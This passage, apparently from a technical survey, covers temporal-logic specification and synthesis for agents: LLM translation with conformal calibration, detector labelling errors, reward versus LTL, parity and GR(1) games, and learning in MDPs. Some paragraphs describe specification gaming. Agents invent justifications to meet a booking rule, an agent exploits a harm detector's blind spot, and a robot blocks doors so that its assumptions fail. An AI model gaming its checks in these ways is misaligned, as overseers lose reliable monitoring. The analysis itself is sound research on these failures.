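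For each calibration task, let F be the lowest confidence that either of two models gave the correct symbol at any step. The task's score is 1 − F, so a high score means that at least one model gave the correct symbol low confidence at some step. With 200 calibration tasks and a target of 95%, the threshold q is the 191st-smallest score. On a new task, the method keeps every symbol with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If the new task comes from the same source as the calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. It therefore exceeds q with probability at most 10/201, just under 5%. Otherwise, the method keeps the correct symbol at every step.

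If only one symbol remains, the method adds it to the formula. If several remain, it runs the second model and keeps only the symbols that remain for both. If there is still more than one, the user chooses. On delivery tasks for robots, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, the method achieved success rates of 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2% for targets of 95%, 97% and 99%. Users had to help with at most 4% of the formulas, compared with 30% to 37% without the second model. Always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer gave a success rate of 87.4%.

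The assurance is an average over tasks from the same source as the calibration tasks and doesn't give a probability for any particular instruction. It also assumes that the user picks the correct symbol whenever it is offered. When Sundarsingh and colleagues switched to communication, conversation and exploration tasks without recalibrating, the success rates fell to between 79.5% and 84.5%. Requests for help rose much less than errors did, to between 3.5% and 6% of formulas, so a user would have had little warning of the errors.

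"Correct" also means correct according to whoever wrote the calibration formulas. One instruction in the data is to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 "while" delivering a pass from a house to an office. The delivery could be a separate goal, or it might have to come after the visit to street 4. The two readings give formulas that are not equivalent. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first and count the second as an error, so a user who meant the second would get the wrong formula and the method would still count it as correct.

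### The labelling problem

Even a correct formula depends on how its atomic propositions are evaluated. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses a corpus of 218,871 requirements, each paired with a formula and English definitions of its propositions. Someone still has to build a detector to determine, at each step, whether each definition applies. This is easy for "the robot is in region a" and very hard for "someone is being harmed". A strategy that provably satisfies □¬harm guarantees only that the detector never reports harm.

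Temporal operators make small detection error rates matter. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful at one step in a thousand, a shield blocks every attempt that the detector recognises, and the detector misses 5% of them. One harmful action then gets through every 20,000 steps on average. Over 10,000 steps, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)^10,000, or about 39%, yet the recorded trace shows no harmful action because the detector missed any that got through. For ◇delivered, a single false detection of delivery makes the formula permanently true.

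The agent may also influence the label. Anand and colleagues found that agents often tried to book business class after inventing the "urgent reason" that the manual required. If a proposition becomes true whenever the agent states a reason, an invented reason helps satisfy the formula as much as a real one does. A planner that searches for ways to satisfy a formula can find cases the detector mislabels without any intention to deceive.

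One response is to restrict formulas to events that a program can observe directly. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does this for agents that act by calling software tools. Each proposition is a fixed test, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a text pattern, or whether a count has passed a limit. These tests are well suited to rules such as "No refund without prior approval, and none above a set amount." The check uses no language model, and every verdict is reproducible.

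A reproducible test can be wrong in the same way every time. It can show that an approval is on record but not that the approval was sensible, and a text pattern for dangerous commands will miss one written in an unexpected form. "Harm" has to be replaced by a list of observable events, and choosing that list raises the original problem of saying what was meant. Anand and colleagues use a language model to label task descriptions and tool results written in ordinary English. This lets their formulas refer to more things, but the labels can be wrong.

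The other reply is to attach error probabilities to the labels, treat each label as evidence about the true state, and compute the probability that the formula is true. This at least makes the 39% explicit. But the error rates must hold in the situations the agent brings about, and rates measured on ordinary data may not. The calculation above also assumes independent errors. If the detector always misses one kind of harm, an agent that discovers this gap can repeat that harm indefinitely.

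### Formulas and reward functions

The usual alternative to a formula is a reward function, which assigns a number to each transition from one state to the next. The agent maximises the expected sum of these numbers, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives, including these two, by which rankings of policies each can produce. A policy fixes the probability of each action in each state, and an LTL formula ranks policies by their probability of satisfying it. LTL and reward functions can each produce rankings that the other can't.

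A world with two states, home and a pit with no way out, illustrates what reward cannot express. At each step at home, the agent jumps into the pit with probability α. The formula □¬pit is true with probability 1 if α = 0. For any larger α, it is true with probability 0, because the agent will eventually jump. Under this formula, α = 0 is therefore best and all other values are equally bad.

If each step that starts at home earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − α)), which is 10 for α = 0, about 9.91 for α = 0.001 and 1 for α = 1. Neither these rewards nor any others can reproduce the formula's ranking, because the expected total changes continuously with α. If every positive α has the same value, α = 0 must have that value too.

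Reward can still teach an agent to stay out of the pit, since α = 0 has the highest total. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings because training often fails to find the best policy, and the ranking of the others then matters. The formula's ranking is not obviously the better one. Most designers would prefer a robot that falls in once in a million steps to one that jumps in immediately, but □¬pit ranks them as equally bad.

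In a second example, the problem also affects which policies are optimal. An agent moves back and forth between two states, starting in either with equal probability, and chooses action A or B in each. The goal is to alternate the actions, so the policies AB and BA are good, while AA and BB are bad. Under any reward function without memory, the totals for AB and BA have the same sum as those for AA and BB, because each pair uses each action once in each state. If AB and BA are both optimal, AA and BB must be optimal too. Such a reward function could still single out AB alone, but not both good policies together. Rewards built from automata can single out both, because automata have memory.

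Subramani and colleagues write this goal as (A → ◯B) ∧ (B → ◯A) and explain it as meaning that A is always followed by B and B by A. The formula has no □, so it constrains only the first two actions. That is enough here because these four policies repeat themselves, but in a richer environment omitting the □ would be a mistake, and it is the most common one in Greenman's study.

Rewards can also express some rankings of policies that LTL can't. Suppose a world has one state and three actions, and each of three policies repeats a different action forever. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 rank the policies first, second and third, with discounted totals of 10, 0 and −10 for γ = 0.9. No LTL formula can rank all three, because nothing is random and each policy produces a single trace that either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so at least two policies must tie. For the same reason, ◇a does not distinguish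 a robot that arrives in 2 steps from one that takes 2,000. When chance is involved, policies can be ranked by their probability of satisfying the formula, but each individual trace still either satisfies it or doesn't.

An arbitrary function from whole trajectories to numbers could express everything either formalism can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms in their comparison are intractable to optimise in general.

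### Degrees of satisfaction

Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the temporal operators but adds degrees. Its basic statements compare measured quantities with thresholds, such as "the position x is at most 0.5 metres", and its operators can carry time limits, so that ◇[0,10] means "within ten seconds". Besides a yes or no, each formula has a robustness score, computed as follows:

- x ≤ c has the score c − x, and x ≥ c has the score x − c
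- ¬φ has the score of φ with its sign reversed
- φ ∧ ψ has the lower of the two scores, and φ ∨ ψ the higher
- □φ has the lowest score of φ at any time in its interval, and ◇φ has the highest

A positive score means that the formula is true and a negative score means that it is false. Let the corridor be continuous, with a true for x ≤ 0.5 and b true for x ≥ 3.5. For three short runs, sampled at five moments, the scores are:

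| Positions in metres | ◇a | □¬b | ◇a ∧ □¬b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.3, 1, 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 2, 1, 0.1, 2, 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2, 1, 0.7, 1, 2 | −0.2 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

The first two runs both satisfy the reach-avoid formula, but the first does so by a wider margin. It would still satisfy the formula as long as each position was off by less than 0.2 metres. The third run misses *a* by 0.2 metres, and a planner can use that distance to measure how far it has to improve, whereas plain LTL would only show that the run failed.

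The score depends only on the worst margin, so a robot that comes within 10 centimetres of b once scores no better than one that stays that close all day. When a formula combines metres with degrees or volts, the minimum compares unlike quantities, so someone has to choose how to scale them. There may be no quantity to measure for "harm". A detector's confidence could be used instead, but then a harmful event that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence would receive a high robustness score.

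## Games against an adversarial environment

In the corridor only the robot moved, so planning meant finding a path. Most agents share their world with people, doors, traffic or other programs that they don't control. Reactive synthesis treats everything outside the agent's control as one opponent, the environment, and looks for a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. The designer doesn't have to believe that the environment is hostile. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes the adversary as a stand-in for unknown behaviour. A strategy that works against the worst environment works against all the others, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance which one the agent will meet.

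### Turns, strategies and winning

The game takes place on a finite directed graph, the game graph. Every vertex belongs to either the agent or the environment and has at least one outgoing edge. A token starts on some vertex, and whoever owns the current vertex moves the token along one of its outgoing edges. The moves continue forever, and the sequence of vertices the token visits is called a play. The labels of these vertices form a trace, and the agent wins the play if the trace satisfies the formula.

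A strategy may depend on the whole history of the play. It is winning from a vertex if a player who follows it wins every play from that vertex, whatever the opponent does. The agent's winning region is the set of vertices from which it has a winning strategy.

The agent must commit to a strategy without knowing what the environment will do later, so it cannot guarantee some formulas that look easy to satisfy. Suppose the agent controls a light, the environment controls a door, and the formula requires the light to be on now if and only if the door is open at the next step. Every behaviour of the door has a matching behaviour of the light, but no strategy guarantees the formula, because the agent must set the light before the door moves.

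A game is determined if, from every vertex, one of the two players has a winning strategy. Games with LTL goals on finite graphs are determined if the players take turns and see each other's moves. So if the agent has no winning strategy, a single environment strategy defeats every strategy the agent could use, and a designer can inspect it to find out why the agent can't win. Determinacy can fail when players move at the same time. For example, suppose two players each show one side of a penny simultaneously, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Neither player has a strategy that guarantees a win.

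### A crossing worked in rounds

A pedestrian crossing can be modelled as a game with five vertices: the near kerb v0, the road v1, a footbridge v2, the far kerb g and a collision h. The agent owns v0 and v2, and the environment (the traffic) owns v1.

- From v0 the agent can move to v1 or v2.
- From v1 the environment can move the token to g or h.
- From v2 the agent can move to g or back to v0.
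- Both g and h are final, so the token stays there forever.

The agent's goal is the reach-avoid formula ◇g ∧ □¬h. Because g is final, a play that reaches g never enters h, so the agent only needs to force the token to g.

A player's attractor to a target is the set of vertices from which that player can force the token into the target. Van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, gives the standard definition in rounds. The set starts as the target. Each round adds every vertex of the player's that has at least one edge into the set, and every vertex of the opponent's whose edges all lead into the set. The process stops when a round adds nothing.

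| Round | Vertex added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | g | it is the target |
| 1 | v2 | the agent can move from v2 to g |
| 2 | v0 | the agent can move from v0 to v2 |
| 3 | none | from v1 the environment can move to h, which is outside the set |

The agent's winning region is therefore {g, v2, v0}. The agent wins by always moving to a vertex from an earlier round, here from v0 to v2 and then from v2 to g. The number of moves remaining is at most the current vertex's round number.

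An agent can stay inside the winning region forever without winning. For example, if it walks back and forth between v0 and v2, it never reaches g. Safety properties are easier in this respect. Any move that stays in the winning region for □¬h keeps h avoidable, so the agent can choose freely among such moves.

Closing the footbridge entrance deletes the edge from v0 to v2. Round 1 still adds v2, but round 2 adds nothing, since the only edge from v0 now leads to v1. The agent loses from v0. The environment's winning strategy is to move from v1 to h, and the agent has no way out of the set {v0, v1, h}. The formula is still satisfiable in this graph, because the play v0, v1, g, g, … makes it true, but the agent has no strategy that guarantees it. If the environment moved at random from v1, the agent would sometimes get across, but v0 still counts as losing in the adversarial analysis.

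If g were not final, the agent might reach g and still enter h afterwards, so the calculation would need two stages. The first stage computes the environment's attractor to h and removes it, leaving the vertices where the agent can avoid h forever. The second computes the agent's attractor to g among the remaining vertices. In the original crossing, the first stage removes h and v1, and the second again gives g, v2 and v0.

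A computer can find an attractor in time proportional to the number of vertices plus the number of edges. For LTLf formulas, finding an attractor is the only game-solving that synthesis requires, since the agent only has to reach an accepting state of the product.

### Goals that never finish

To satisfy a recurrence property, the agent must be able to force another visit to an accepting vertex after each one, so computing a single attractor is not enough. The standard algorithm for Büchi games computes the agent's attractor to the accepting vertices, then discards any accepting vertex from which the agent cannot ensure that the next move stays in the attractor. It repeats both steps with the remaining accepting vertices until there are none to discard.

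If the agent's goal in the crossing example is to return to the near kerb infinitely often, v0 is the only accepting vertex. The attractor to v0 is {v0, v2}. The agent can move from v0 to v2, which is in the attractor, so the algorithm keeps v0 and the agent wins from both vertices by walking back and forth. If the footbridge entrance is closed, the attractor is still {v0, v2}, but the only move from v0 leads outside it. The algorithm then discards v0, which leaves no accepting vertex, so the winning region is empty.

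Formulas that mix recurrence and persistence require parity games. In the product of a game graph with a deterministic parity automaton, each vertex has a number from the automaton, and the agent again needs the highest number that recurs infinitely often to be odd. A Büchi game is the special case in which accepting vertices have the number 1 and all others have 0.

Parity games are positionally determined, which means that from every vertex one of the players can win with a memoryless strategy, one that depends only on the current vertex. The agent therefore needs no memory beyond the automaton's state. Whichever player wins, the winner's memoryless strategy also gives a short proof of the result. Once that strategy is fixed, only the loser has choices left, and a program can quickly check that the loser cannot reach a winning cycle. Deciding who wins is therefore in both NP and co-NP.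 Van der Heijden notes that few well-known problems were in both classes without a known polynomial-time algorithm, integer factoring being another.

### What synthesis costs

In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that deciding whether an LTL formula has a winning strategy takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. Some algorithm always finishes within that time, and no algorithm can do essentially better on every formula.

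Most of the complexity comes from the deterministic automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential. Solving the game adds comparatively little, even with slow algorithms. There are only exponentially many parity numbers, so an algorithm whose exponent grows with the logarithm of their number still finishes in doubly exponential time. A faster algorithm for parity games would therefore help tools solve the large games they already have, but it could not remove the second exponential.

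### How hard are parity games?

Van der Heijden traces the question of whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time to Emerson and Jutla in 1991. The first algorithms took exponential time. Around the turn of the century the bound fell to n^O(√n) for a game with n vertices. Calude, Jain and colleagues made the large advance in 2017. Their paper, *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, gives an algorithm that runs in time O(n^(log m + 6)), where m is the number of distinct parity numbers. The exponent is 10 for 16 parity numbers and 14 for 256. The bound is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows, but only logarithmically. They also proved a bound of O(n⁵ + 2^(m log m + 6m)), in which the exponent of n doesn't depend on m. On the blog Computational Complexity, *Favorite Theorems* (2024) called the result surprising and listed follow-up work, including an algorithm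 that needs nearly linear memory.

In a November 2025 preprint, van der Heijden announced an algorithm that takes time O(n²(n + e)) for a game with e edges. It finds a region that one player certainly wins, removes it, and repeats this on the rest. As described in the preprint, however, the algorithm gives a wrong answer on the following game with four vertices. The players are Even and Odd, and by the preprint's convention Even wins if the lowest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The vertices p, q, r and s have the numbers 1, 2, 2 and 0. Odd owns q and can move from there to r or s. The other vertices have one edge each: p to q, r to q, and s to p.

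If a play visits s infinitely often, the lowest recurring number is 0. If not, the play eventually alternates between q and r, and the lowest recurring number is 2. Both numbers are even, so Even wins from every vertex. The algorithm's first pass, however, assigns all four vertices to Odd. It starts with p, the only vertex with an odd number, and finds that Odd can force the token to p from anywhere. It would discard p if Even could force a visit to s from p, but Even can't, because Odd can stay between q and r. If Odd avoids s this way, though, the token never returns to p. The theorem that every region removed has the right winner is therefore false, and the preprint doesn't settle the question.

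Parity games can also be reduced to linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The reduction in *From Parity and Payoff Games to Linear Programming* (Schewe, 2009) first turns the parity game into a mean-payoff game, where each move has a weight and one player tries to raise the long-run average while the other tries to lower it. The weights are powers of the number of vertices, positive for one player's numbers and negative for the other's, so that the highest number on any cycle outweighs all the rest.

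The conditions for winning this game contain both minima and maxima. Linear inequalities can express the minima directly, because "v is at most the minimum of x and y" means that v ≤ x and v ≤ y. Schewe approximates the maximum of x and y by log_b(bˣ + bʸ). If the base b is large, this is only slightly more than the maximum, and the error is too small to change the winner. Taking bˣ and bʸ as the unknowns then makes every inequality linear.

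This introduces enormous coefficients, because the weights now appear as exponents. In Schewe's worked example, which has four vertices, one coefficient is 82⁴, or 45,212,176. In general the coefficients are doubly exponential in the number of distinct parity numbers, so writing them down takes exponentially many digits. The reduction is efficient only under unit-cost arithmetic, where an addition or multiplication counts as one step however long the numbers are.

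OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. Earlier methods were only weakly polynomial, meaning that they perform more arithmetic operations when the input numbers have more digits (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). The new algorithm's operation count doesn't depend on the digits. Schewe thought such a result would likely lead to a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games. Applying the new algorithm to his linear programs isn't enough to produce one. It needs only polynomially many operations, but on an ordinary computer each operation may involve numbers of exponential length.

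Another result from the same month applies more directly to parity games. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which are turn-based games that may include chance moves. Standard reductions convert parity games into these stochastic games in polynomial time, so an algorithm that solves the whole class in polynomial time would do the same for parity games. Weeks earlier, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) had listed quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games.

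### GR(1): a cheaper class of formulas

Another way to reduce the cost is to restrict the formulas. Generalized reactivity (1), or GR(1), allows goals of the form

(□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ) → (□◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ).

The A's are assumptions about the environment and the G's are guarantees the agent must provide. If the environment makes each assumption true infinitely often, the agent must make each guarantee true infinitely often. The game graph encodes rules about single steps, such as which rooms adjoin one another. In Krishna and colleagues' example, a vacuum-cleaning robot must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often.

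GR(1) avoids the general translation into a deterministic automaton. It needs only the kind of counter used to reduce several accepting sets to one. One counter waits for each assumption to be met in turn and then starts a new round, and a second does the same for the guarantees. Three parity numbers then express the goal: 3 when the guarantee counter completes a round, 2 when only the assumption counter does, and 1 otherwise. The highest number that occurs infinitely often is odd exactly when the guarantees keep being met or some assumption eventually stops being met, so the parity condition is equivalent to the implication from assumptions to guarantees.

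A graph with N vertices becomes a parity game with at most N × m × n vertices. For example, 1,000 vertices, three assumptions and four guarantees give at most 12,000 vertices. Methods much older than the 2017 algorithm can solve parity games with only three numbers in polynomial time. The graph may be large, since k yes-or-no propositions can describe 2ᵏ situations, but that is one exponential instead of the two for full LTL. Krishna and colleagues also describe GR(1) synthesis as an exponential improvement over full LTL synthesis.

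### Winning for the wrong reason

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, and this causes two problems in GR(1).

The agent may win by making the assumptions fail. For example, the vacuum robot can park beside a door so that it can never open. The assumption about that door is then false, so the implication is true and the robot wins without cleaning anything. A designer who foresees this can forbid the robot to block doors, but the synthesis algorithm searches through every strategy and may find another way to violate the assumptions that the designer didn't foresee.

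The agent may also drop all its guarantees as soon as one assumption fails. If one door stays locked permanently, the formula is true even if the robot never visits the rooms it can still reach. Krishna and colleagues describe a game in which every winning strategy has this flaw. In each round Eve, the agent, shows heads or tails. Adam, the environment, sees her choice and then shows heads or tails himself or skips the round. Eve wants infinitely many matches on heads and infinitely many on tails, assuming Adam shows each side infinitely often.

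Eve wins by showing heads until Adam shows heads, then tails until he shows tails, and so on. If she switched sooner, Adam could time his choices to keep showing both sides without ever matching her. But if Adam never shows heads and shows tails every other round, Eve ends up showing heads forever and gets no further matches, when she could have had infinitely many on tails. This still counts as a win under the formula because Adam broke an assumption. Krishna and colleagues prove that every winning strategy must eventually follow this tactic, so choosing a different winning strategy would not help.

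One can stop the agent from sabotaging the assumptions by requiring a *graceful* strategy, which always leaves the environment able to fulfil all of them. Work on "environmentally friendly" synthesis and on "obliging games" takes this approach. To address the second problem, one can require a *robust* strategy, which must fulfil as many guarantees as possible when some of the assumptions fail. Such strategies still treat the environment as an adversary. An adversary could open a few doors only while the robot is far away and close them as it approaches, so the robot might still be unable to ensure any guarantee.

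If the two repairs are combined in the obvious way, both the time needed and the size of the strategy are doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees. Krishna and colleagues instead prepare a graceful strategy for each subset of the assumptions and choose among these strategies as the agent runs. To do this, they have to stop treating the environment as fully adversarial.

### When no winning strategy exists

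Determinacy gives the agent no guidance in positions where the environment has a winning strategy. In *Admissibility Over Winning*, Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024) discuss a robot that has to move a box to a goal location while a person can always interfere. The robot has no winning strategy, so ordinary synthesis stops, even though the person may not want to interfere. Muvvala and Lahijanian want the robot to make a sensible attempt anyway.

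In this game, each robot action has a positive cost, the person's actions have zero cost, and a play that never completes the task has infinite cost. One strategy dominates another if its cost is never higher, whatever the environment does, and is lower against at least one environment strategy. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it, and admissible strategies always exist, even when winning ones don't.

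In the crossing with the footbridge entrance closed, suppose each of the agent's moves costs 1 and the agent can also wait at v0 for a cost of 1. Waiting forever has infinite cost against every environment. Stepping into the road has cost 1 if the environment then moves to g and infinite cost if it moves to h, so it dominates waiting forever. It doesn't dominate waiting once and then going, however, because the traffic might hit the agent if it goes at once but not if it goes a step later. By the same reasoning, waiting any finite number of steps before going is admissible, so admissibility rules out waiting forever but still allows many strategies.

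Admissibility can even permit an unnecessary risk. In the original crossing, the footbridge costs 2 and always works, while the road costs 1 if the environment cooperates. Each strategy has the lower cost against some environment, so neither dominates the other, and taking the road is admissible even though a safe route exists. If only success counted, the footbridge would dominate the road.

Muvvala and Lahijanian therefore add an order of priorities. They divide the states into a winning region, where the robot can force success, a pending region, where it can succeed only with the environment's cooperation, and a losing region, from which the goal is out of reach. The priorities are:

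1. If the robot can guarantee the task, it must do so, and it should use any help it gets along the way.
2. If not, it must make sure that it never violates the task, while keeping success possible.
3. If it can't ensure that either, it should assume that the environment won't always make the worst move, and minimise the worst-case cost on that assumption.

For example, when the robot has to build an arch, the second rule favours an admissible first move after which some way to finish the arch always remains over another admissible move that would let the person make finishing it impossible. Muvvala and Lahijanian prove that a strategy with these priorities always exists and give an algorithm that finds one in time polynomial in the size of the game.

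The third rule needs care when some failures are worse than others. With the footbridge closed, no strategy both rules out a collision and keeps g possible. Under the priorities, the agent then enters the road, because waiting forever and entering h both have infinite cost. A designer who wants the agent to stay on the kerb instead should keep □¬h as a strict requirement and let the agent make a best effort only for ◇g. The agent would then wait at v0.

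### Environments with goals of their own

Drivers usually want to reach their own destinations and have no interest in hitting anyone. Rational synthesis uses such knowledge by giving each player in the environment its own formula. It then looks for strategies in Nash equilibrium, where no player whose formula is false could make it true by changing only its own strategy.

Rational synthesis has two versions. In the cooperative version, the task is to decide whether some equilibrium satisfies the agent's formula, assuming the other players will follow that equilibrium. In the non-cooperative version, it is to find a strategy for the agent that satisfies its formula in every equilibrium the other players might reach.

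When the footbridge entrance at the crossing is closed and there is no option to wait, the result depends on the environment's own formula. If the formula is ◇g, the environment moves from v1 to g in every equilibrium, so the agent gets across under both cooperative and non-cooperative synthesis. If it is ◇h, the agent gets across under neither. If the formula is true whichever way the environment moves, both moves belong to equilibria, so cooperative synthesis succeeds and non-cooperative synthesis fails.

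These guarantees hold only if the other players' goals match the formulas the designer gave them and the players pursue those goals competently. Muvvala and Lahijanian make a similar objection to earlier work on admissibility, which assumed that every player's objective was known and that every player would choose an admissible strategy. They consider these assumptions unrealistic for robots working around people, so their method assumes nothing about what the person wants.

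## Random environments with known and unknown probabilities

The adversarial analysis treats a road that is safe nine times in ten the same as a road where every driver is trying to hit the agent. If the environment picks its moves at random with fixed probabilities, the agent can look for the strategy most likely to satisfy its formula. Standard algorithms find that strategy when the agent knows the probabilities. When the agent has to learn them, no number of trials fixed in advance gives a guarantee for most LTL formulas, so it needs extra assumptions or a prior.

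### Maximising the probability of a formula

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent picks an action and the next state is random. P(s, α, s′) is the probability that action α in state s leads to state s′. Once the agent fixes a strategy, the set of traces that satisfy a given LTL formula has a definite probability, and the agent aims to choose a strategy that maximizes it.

When the footbridge entrance at the pedestrian crossing is closed, the only move from the near kerb v0 is onto the road v1. Suppose v1 leads to the far kerb g with probability 0.9 and to a collision h with probability 0.1. The agent then satisfies ◇g ∧ □¬h from v0 with probability 0.9, whereas it lost from v0 against an adversary. If the footbridge is open, the best strategy is to use it, since that succeeds with probability 1.

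Chance also differs from an adversary when the agent can try again. Suppose the worst the traffic could do was turn the agent back to v0. An adversary could do this forever, but random traffic does it n times in a row with probability 0.1ⁿ, so ◇g has probability 1. A trace on which the agent never gets across still exists, but its probability is 0.

When a bad outcome is permanent, the agent's chance of avoiding it shrinks with each risky step. With a 1% risk of entering h at every step, the agent survives 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and 500 steps with probability 0.7%. Since 0.99ⁿ tends to 0, □¬h has probability 0, like □¬pit in the earlier example. With a constant risk of one in a million per step, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps, but □¬h still has probability 0. In a finite MDP, □¬h has a positive probability only if the agent can reach states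 where it can stay forever with no risk of entering h.

### End components

The end components of an MDP are the parts where an agent can stay forever. An end component is a set of states, with one or more chosen actions in each, such that no chosen action can lead out of the set and the agent can get from any state to any other by chosen actions. An agent that keeps picking among these actions at random never leaves and visits every state in the set infinitely often. Conversely, whatever strategy the agent follows, the states and actions that it uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1.

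In a slippery version of the five-cell corridor, the robot in cells 1 to 3 moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. From either end, it has to step back inside. Every action in cells 1 to 3 can move the robot in either direction, so the only end component is the whole corridor. It contains cell 0, so the robot can satisfy □◇a with probability 1. But it can't satisfy ◇a ∧ □¬b, because it will eventually slip into cell 4, where b holds.

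If the robot can now park in cell 0, that cell and the action "park" form an end component by themselves, and the robot only has to reach cell 0 before it enters cell 4. Two moves from cell 2 take it to cell 0 with probability 0.81, to cell 4 with probability 0.01, and otherwise back to cell 2. It therefore parks safely with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%.

The general method forms the product of the MDP and an automaton for the formula. An end component of the product is accepting if it contains an accepting state or, for a parity automaton, if the highest number in it is odd. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, use this fact to treat reachability as the core problem for all of LTL. They also point out that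 the set of states from which the agent can win with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible. The exact transition probabilities are needed only to compute the probability of reaching that set.

For this last computation, let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching the target from state s. V is 1 in the target, and elsewhere

V(s) = max over α of Σ P(s, α, s′) V(s′), summing over the next states s′.

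A program can start from a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 outside the target and apply the equation to both until they nearly meet. End components can prevent this. In an example from Palasamudram and colleagues, half the runs from the start state reach the target and half enter a two-state loop without a target. Each state in the loop takes its upper bound from the other, so both stay at 1, and the bounds for the start state stay at 0.5 and 1. To fix this, the program merges each such loop into a single state and gives the option of staying there its true value, 0.

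### Chance and an opponent together

Some environments contain both chance and an opponent. For example, a robot's wheels may slip at random while a person decides whether to stand in its way. In a turn-based stochastic game, the agent picks the action in some states and the opponent picks it in others, and each action leads to a random next state. The agent looks for the strategy with the highest worst-case probability of satisfying the formula, where the worst case is the opponent's most damaging reply.

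The best strategy in such a game can seem counterintuitive. In *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a robot whose task is ◇□charging, which means it must eventually stay charging forever. One route leads to the charging station with probability 1, but an opponent there can keep moving the robot away, so the worst-case probability of completing the task is 0. On the other route, the robot has a 10% chance of getting stuck at a charger, where the opponent can't move it. Getting stuck there satisfies the formula, so this route is better, with a worst-case probability of 0.1.

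This problem also reduces to reachability. Once both players fix memoryless strategies in the product with a parity automaton, only chance determines the play, and the agent wins if the play settles into a set of states whose highest number is odd. The worst-case probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the worst-case probability of reaching such a set.

### Rewards from an automaton

When the agent knows the states and actions but not the probabilities, it can only learn by trying actions and observing the results. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a discounted total of rewards, so a common approach is to run the automaton alongside the world and give the agent a reward whenever the automaton reaches an accepting state. In simple versions of this approach, a bad strategy can have the highest discounted total.

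Suppose the goal is ◇g, with a reward of 1 on first reaching g and a discount factor γ of 0.9. Crossing the footbridge, now longer than before, takes four moves and always works, while the road takes two moves and works with probability 0.9. The road is then worth 0.9 × 0.9² ≈ 0.73 and the footbridge 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so a learner that maximises reward takes the road. The footbridge is worth more only if γ² is greater than 0.9, so γ must be above about 0.949. If the road's risk were one in a thousand, γ would have to be above 0.9995. A designer who doesn't know the risk can't tell how high γ must be for the learner to choose the footbridge.

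*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that discounted rewards can fail to capture reachability, even when they depend on the whole history. For some sets of states and actions, every discounted reward has transition probabilities under which a strategy that maximizes the reward is suboptimal for reachability.

Long-run average reward removes the problem for reachability and safety properties, but it fails for □◇b. Suppose one strategy always visits b once every thousand steps. With probability 0.9, a second strategy visits b every other step forever, and otherwise it ends in a place without b. The second strategy has the higher average reward, 0.45 against 0.001, but it satisfies □◇b only with probability 0.9, while the first satisfies it with probability 1. Alur and colleagues proved that every average-reward scheme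 that depends only on the formula fails in some world.

A better scheme discounts mainly at accepting states. Each visit to one gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and multiplies all later rewards by γ₁, while other steps discount later rewards only slightly. The rewards from infinitely many visits then add up to about (1 − γ₁)(1 + γ₁ + γ₁² + …) = 1, even if the visits are far apart. If the visits stop after the k-th, the rewards add up to at most 1 − γ₁ᵏ, which is close to 0 when γ₁ is close enough to 1.

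How close γ₁ has to be to 1 again depends on the unknown probabilities. Suppose a strategy repeats a loop containing an accepting state but has a 1% chance per round of leaving the loop for good, so that it satisfies the formula with probability 0. With γ₁ = 0.99, its expected total is still about 0.50, which is higher than that of a strategy that satisfies the formula 40% of the time. Raising γ₁ to 0.999 reduces the total to about 0.09, but if the chance of leaving were 0.01% per round, the total would still be 0.91. Alur and colleagues describe several published schemes that are correct for every large enough value of such a parameter, but in all of them, how large is enough depends on the unknown probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues report that a 2024 method avoids choosing one value by solving a sequence of problems with discount factors that approach 1. Its strategies converge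 to the best possible probability, but the method provides no way to tell when they are good enough.

Bozkurt and colleagues extend the idea to games with an opponent. They use a parity automaton with numbers 0 to κ − 1 and a small positive number r. A state with number c gets the discount factor 1 − r^(κ−c), and a reward of r^(κ−c) if c is odd. As r shrinks, the total approaches 1 if the highest recurring number is odd and 0 if it is even, because the heavier discounting at states with that even number outweighs the rewards from smaller odd numbers. An earlier paper by Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, used Rabin automata, but for formulas that need more than one pair, its method gave only a lower bound on the probability.

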